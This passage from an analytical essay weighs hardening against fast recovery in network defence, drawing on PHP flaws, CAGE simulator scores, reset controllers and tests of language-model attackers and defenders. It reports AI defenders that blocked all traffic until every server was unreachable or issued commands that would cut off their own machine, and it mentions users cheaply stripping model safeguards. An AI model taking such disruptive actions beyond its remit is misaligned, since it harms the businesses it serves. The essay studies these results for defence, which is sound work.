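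In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A few days later, another flaw was reported that reopened the same attack route. The maintainers also have to read far more reports than before. Between July and mid-October they published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through over 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

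#### Systems that get no patch

The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or older, but many servers still run these versions. Their owners have to upgrade, which can break an old website, or find someone else to write a patch. This is hardest for small firms. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that large organisations patch immediately, while small and medium businesses often lack the budget.

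PHP is also built into products whose owners may not know they have it. Cisco and Oracle published lists of affected products, and Cisco was still checking others almost a week after the patches came out. A company can't fix these products until the manufacturer supplies a patch, which may never happen if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device. The owner then has to replace the device or cut it off from the internet.

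### Does hardening have to be perfect?

Critics of prevention say that flaws like these will always exist. In Palo Alto Networks' *Resilience by Design* (2025), the company calls the pursuit of perfect security a fool's errand when an attacker can find and use an unknown flaw within minutes. It says that security teams take 145 hours on average to resolve an alert, far longer than an AI-assisted theft of data. (Resolving an alert includes the investigation, so the first useful response may come much sooner.)

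The company itself first recommends narrow permissions and separate compartments, which are both forms of hardening. Its objection is therefore to relying on a single perimeter defence rather than to hardening in general, and Hutchins would share that objection. The company also sells software for the detection and automatic response it recommends.

In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, David Bianco of Splunk, another security vendor, gives the main reply. An attacker who gets past the outer defences still has to explore the network, gain more access and reach a target, and defenders need to interrupt only one of these steps. Bianco therefore thinks that time inside a network is a liability for the attacker. On this view, hardening only has to prolong attacks enough for something else to stop them, much as slower re-entry gives a reset schedule more time to work.

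Suppose each step of an attack has a 20% chance of setting off a true alarm. Software can isolate the attacker immediately, or people can do it in 30 minutes. Hardening raises the number of steps from three to ten. The table gives the attacker's chance of success:

| Steps needed | Response to an alarm | Ten minutes per step | One minute per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | People, after 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
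| 3 | Software, at once | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | People, after 30 minutes | 21% | 100% |
| 10 | Software, at once | 11% | 11% |

With ten slow steps, an alarm in any of the first seven gives people enough time to respond, so the attacker succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or 21%. If AI cuts each step to a minute, the attack ends before anyone can respond, and the extra steps give no protection. With automatic isolation, all ten steps still protect the defender, because the attacker must avoid an alarm at every one, however fast it moves. Hutchins's case therefore depends heavily on his acceptance of automatic isolation.

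Bianco is less confident than Hutchins that attackers' use of AI changes little. He thinks agents may set off more alarms than careful people and fall for decoys more easily. But an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing can tolerate failing 95% of the time. In the best case in the table, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker's attempts are independent only if the defender learns nothing from the failed ones. Bianco argues that once defenders identify an attacker's tools, they can block those tools everywhere. That may work less well against an agent like JADEPUFFER's, which writes new code whenever the old code fails. A patch would still have closed the vulnerability it used to get in.

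## Where should a defender choose recovery, and where hardening?

Researchers have studied this choice by letting software defend a network. At each step the software can reset a machine, take a milder action or wait, and the researchers score it on the losses caused by both the attack and the defence.

### What a reset costs in CAGE 2

The best-known test is CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 competition that runs on a simulator called CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, explain the rules. The attacker starts with full control of one office computer, from which the defender can't remove it, and tries to reach a server that a factory depends on. At every step the defender loses:

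- 0.1 points for each further computer under the attacker's full control
- 1 point for each server under its full control
- 1 point for restoring a machine
- 10 points if the attacker disrupts the factory's server

Restoring a machine always removes the attacker but carries a penalty. A milder action, "remove", carries no penalty but works only until the attacker has administrator rights. Decoys (fake services that waste the attacker's time) also carry no penalty. Under these penalties, restoring a server is worthwhile if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for more than one step. Restoring an office computer is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps or used it to reach something more valuable.

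Over 100 steps, the best defender lost about 11 points to an attacker that knew the network and about 17 to one that had to explore it. The weakest lost 54 and 68, respectively. The winning team's software mostly inspected machines and removed the attacker early, while other strong entries relied on decoys. A decoy takes one step to set up and usually delays the attacker by at least two.

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined the entries that came first and third. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker administrator rights immediately. Between 65% and 70% of the restores were unnecessary, because the attacker had only ordinary access and the penalty-free action would have worked. A real defender might still prefer to restore, since it rarely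 knows how much access an intruder has or what the intruder left behind.

The scores may be unreliable. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the simulator, including defensive actions that didn't work as intended and break-ins that the defender often couldn't see. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) describes a method that beats the winner, but its higher score may not mean it defends better, because the simulator is faulty.

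CAGE Challenge 4 has a larger network, and a restore there takes five steps. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that its simulator deducts a point for every restore a defender orders, even if it then discards the order because the defender is busy. The published scoring tables don't list this penalty, yet it makes up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two leading defenders. Two runs of the same defender on the same scenarios could differ by 14.9 points, although first and second place were less than five points apart.

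### Resetting when a break-in looks likely

TOLERANCE, the system in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, resets a replica once the estimated chance of a break-in passes a threshold. Its designers, Hammar and Stadler, put the program that makes this estimate outside the part of the machine an intruder can reach.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over a replica each minute, and a burst of alerts is ten times as likely on a compromised replica as on a healthy one. Before any alerts, the odds of a break-in are 1 to 9. A burst raises them to 10 to 9, a probability of 53%. If the threshold for a reset is 60%, the controller waits. A second burst a minute later raises the probability to 93%, and the controller resets the replica.

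Hammar and Stadler tested this on real software in an emulated network. Each replica had a weak password or a known flaw, and a reset replaced it with one chosen at random from ten types. Other programs ran in the background to produce false alerts. With three replicas at the start, the results were:

| When replicas are reset | Service correct and available | Average time from break-in to reset |
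|---|---|---|
| Never | 8% | No reset |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes, with extra replicas after many alerts | 95% | 5.4 minutes |
| When a break-in looks likely (TOLERANCE) | 99% | 1.4 minutes |

Availability improves only slightly over a 15-minute schedule. The larger benefit is that an intruder has about a quarter as much time, although 1.4 minutes is still plenty of time to copy a small customer list. All ten attacks began with a network scan, and several involved guessing passwords, which tends to set off alarms. An intruder who logged in quietly with a stolen password would probably last longer.

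### Language models as defenders

In early tests, language models defended networks poorly. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to defend the CAGE 4 network. It lost 2,547 points on average, against 493 for defenders trained in the simulator. The language models tended to choose decoys over restores, perhaps because of the emphasis in their instructions on how restores disrupt users. These were small models, and much stronger ones have since been released.

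In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6 to attack networks of virtual machines. Without a defender, it captured all six targets on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. When another copy of the model defended with administrator access to every machine, the attacker captured none on either network within an hour. The defender achieved this mainly by hardening, but on the larger network it blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would have forced a real business to close.

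*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) measured the same trade-off in contests between AI agents. Defenders patched flaws in 54% of cases, while attackers got in 28% of the time. But when a patch counted only if the service stayed available, the defenders' success rate fell to 24%, which was no longer significantly different, statistically, from the attackers' rate.

A reset does not keep out an attacker who can log back in with a stolen credential. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on two test networks with office computers and industrial equipment. Its defender combines fixed rules with a language model that has a record of earlier attacks and responses. When the rules alone ended each of the attacker's sessions, the attacker started another with the same credential. The language model detected the repetition and restricted the credential instead.

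The model needed carefully prepared information to do this. Given raw security logs instead, GPT-4o-mini issued 469 commands, 313 of which would have cut off the defender's own machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued 20 commands from raw logs, all of them wrong. The tests also did not include attackers that study the defence and adapt to it, as a capable AI attacker might.

Designs that limit the model more may be safer. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) lets a model request only actions from a fixed list. The system contained 13 of 18 attacks by blocking network traffic, and four of the five failures came from badly formatted answers. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a method that checks each proposed recovery step against the system's constraints and the step's predicted effects. The method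 cut recovery times by up to 30% compared with leading models, but it was tested on recorded incidents rather than live ones.

### How far do simulations carry over?

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that software can learn the quirks of a simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested this by training defenders in a simulator and moving them to a network of 37 virtual machines. The defenders could shut machines down or isolate them. The table shows the average combined cost of the attack and the defence while simulated employees were working:

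| Defender | Attacker with a fixed target | Attacker that explored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule that reacts to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best trained software | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker with a fixed target, doing nothing led to smaller losses than any automatic defence. Ordinary work caused false alerts, and the software shut down machines that nobody had attacked. The human participants were much better than the software at ignoring false alerts, but there were only five of them, so their results are a rough guide.

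These defenders couldn't restore a machine and put it back into service. If they could have done so within minutes, their mistakes would have done less harm, as in the eBid experiment, where the recovery manager could be wrong 98% of the time. Automatic resets are therefore reasonable for machines that are quick to replace, but risky for the rest. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that lets a defender trained this way choose its responses on a live network.

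### Five kinds of system

A simple formula helps to apply this to a particular system:

yearly loss = break-ins per year × (permanent harm + hours to recover × cost per hour)

Hardening reduces the number of break-ins, and so reduces both the permanent harm and the loss from being closed, while faster recovery reduces only the loss from being closed. Suppose the bicycle shop has one break-in a year, takes ten hours to recover and loses £50 for each hour it is closed. If the intruder reaches only the web server and does £100 of permanent harm, the yearly loss is £600. Recovering ten times faster cuts it to £150, while halving the number of break-ins cuts it to £300. If the intruder instead copies the customer list and does £20,000 of permanent harm, recovering ten times faster saves only about 2% of the loss, while halving the number of break-ins still saves half.

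This assumes that the owner also fixes the flaw the intruder used. The reset times below are rough estimates for well-prepared owners.

| System | Can the owner undo the harm? | Time for a reset | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless web service | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | Recovery |
| Customer database | Altered data usually, copied data never | Hours, or weeks if someone must check the records | Hardening, then protected backups |
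| Identity system | Accounts yes, but not what intruders did with them | Hours to days | Hardening, then an offline copy |
| Industrial control equipment | Settings yes, damage and injuries no | Minutes for a program, months for broken machinery | Isolation and physical safety limits |
| Store of AI model weights | Not after theft | Minutes to hours, but this doesn't help after theft | Hardening |

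A stateless web service keeps no lasting data, so its owner can replace it even if she only weakly suspects a break-in. But if the service holds a key that can issue refunds, a break-in can do permanent harm, and she should move that key elsewhere.

A defender of a customer database should first limit what a stolen login can read. The web server may need one customer's address at a time, but it doesn't need to request all of them. The next priority is to keep backups that an intruder can't delete.

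An identity system is a bad candidate for automatic resets. Boboila and colleagues give the example of the main administrator account on a Windows network. Services, scheduled tasks and open sessions may all have saved its password, and nobody can reliably list them during an attack. Changing the password could therefore stop legitimate programs, and defenders need the same account to recover the network. Their system instead restricts where the account can log in and calls in a person. An organisation can make a reset much safer by listing in advance which programs use the account.

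Industrial equipment gives the defender two advantages. In BlueSTAR's test networks, which follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an attacker has to get through the office network and a single gateway before reaching the machinery. The defender can also measure a water tank's level directly, but has to infer an intruder's progress through office computers from indirect signs. Those measurements shouldn't pass through the equipment under attack, because an attacker can falsify them, as Stuxnet did. A mechanical overflow or pressure valve works even if every computer is compromised. Automatic restarts of industrial equipment are dangerous, because a pump or furnace may have to be in a particular state before it starts.

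Defenders of model weights should put almost all their effort into preventing theft. Resetting the machines around the stored weights helps mainly by interrupting a long copying process.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance recommends both recovery and hardening. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) lists protection and recovery among six functions that every organisation needs. NIST's older *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) recommends that organisations map which systems depend on which others, practise their plans, and find out how far an intruder has got before they start to rebuild.

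The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends offline, encrypted, regularly tested backups and up-to-date images of important systems. During an attack, it advises staff to isolate affected machines immediately, and to disconnect the network at the switches if several parts of it are affected. Staff should coordinate by telephone, because intruders may be reading their email.

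In October 2025, after the attacks on Marks and Spencer, Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put more weight on being able to work without computers. It told companies to plan for this and for rebuilding their IT quickly, and to keep the plans on paper or offline.

Most of this advice predates the first intrusions by AI agents. The instruction to isolate machines immediately is the hardest to follow against a faster attacker.

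### Who can afford a system that is easy to rebuild?

For the bicycle shop, running a second server for ten minutes each night adds only about 0.7% to the bill for one server. Writing and testing the rebuild scripts costs more. If a freelancer charges £2,000 and each faster recovery saves £450, the scripts pay for themselves by the fifth break-in. They are worth more than those savings because the owner also uses them to install updates and replace failed servers. She should first add a second login check to her hosting account, since that would take only a few minutes.

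Preparing to rebuild quickly would cost much more for large organisations with old software, such as Ireland's health service and the British Library. The organisations that would gain most from fast recovery would often have to replace the most software first.

Running an AI defender is comparatively cheap. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a single defending agent with access to the whole network cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session of up to an hour. Boboila and colleagues estimate that continuous use of Claude Opus 4.7 would cost about $2,000 a year with prepared information, compared with $37 million if the model had to read every log. Neither study's figures include the staff and monitoring equipment the defender depends on.

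### Resilience for a whole society

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want governments to reform institutions to strengthen it.

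One reason to agree is that controls on AI models are unreliable. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release models without safeguards, that users can cheaply remove other models' safeguards, and that thieves could steal the weights. It is also hard to block attackers from using a model without blocking defenders, since both use it to find flaws. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) therefore recommends preparing society for advanced AI, in addition to controlling how companies develop and release it.

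Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put much more emphasis on control in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that governments should keep advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and other hostile groups, much as they restrict materials for nuclear weapons. This approach has an obvious advantage where one successful attack could do permanent, large-scale harm.

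Slow institutions are a problem for the resilience argument too. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that safety-critical fields adopt new AI methods decades late, with good reason. It cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. But criminals don't need the reliability that hospitals do, so they can adopt new models while defenders are still testing them.

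Restrictions can give defenders some of that time, as restricted access to OpenAI's models did before the PHP emergency.
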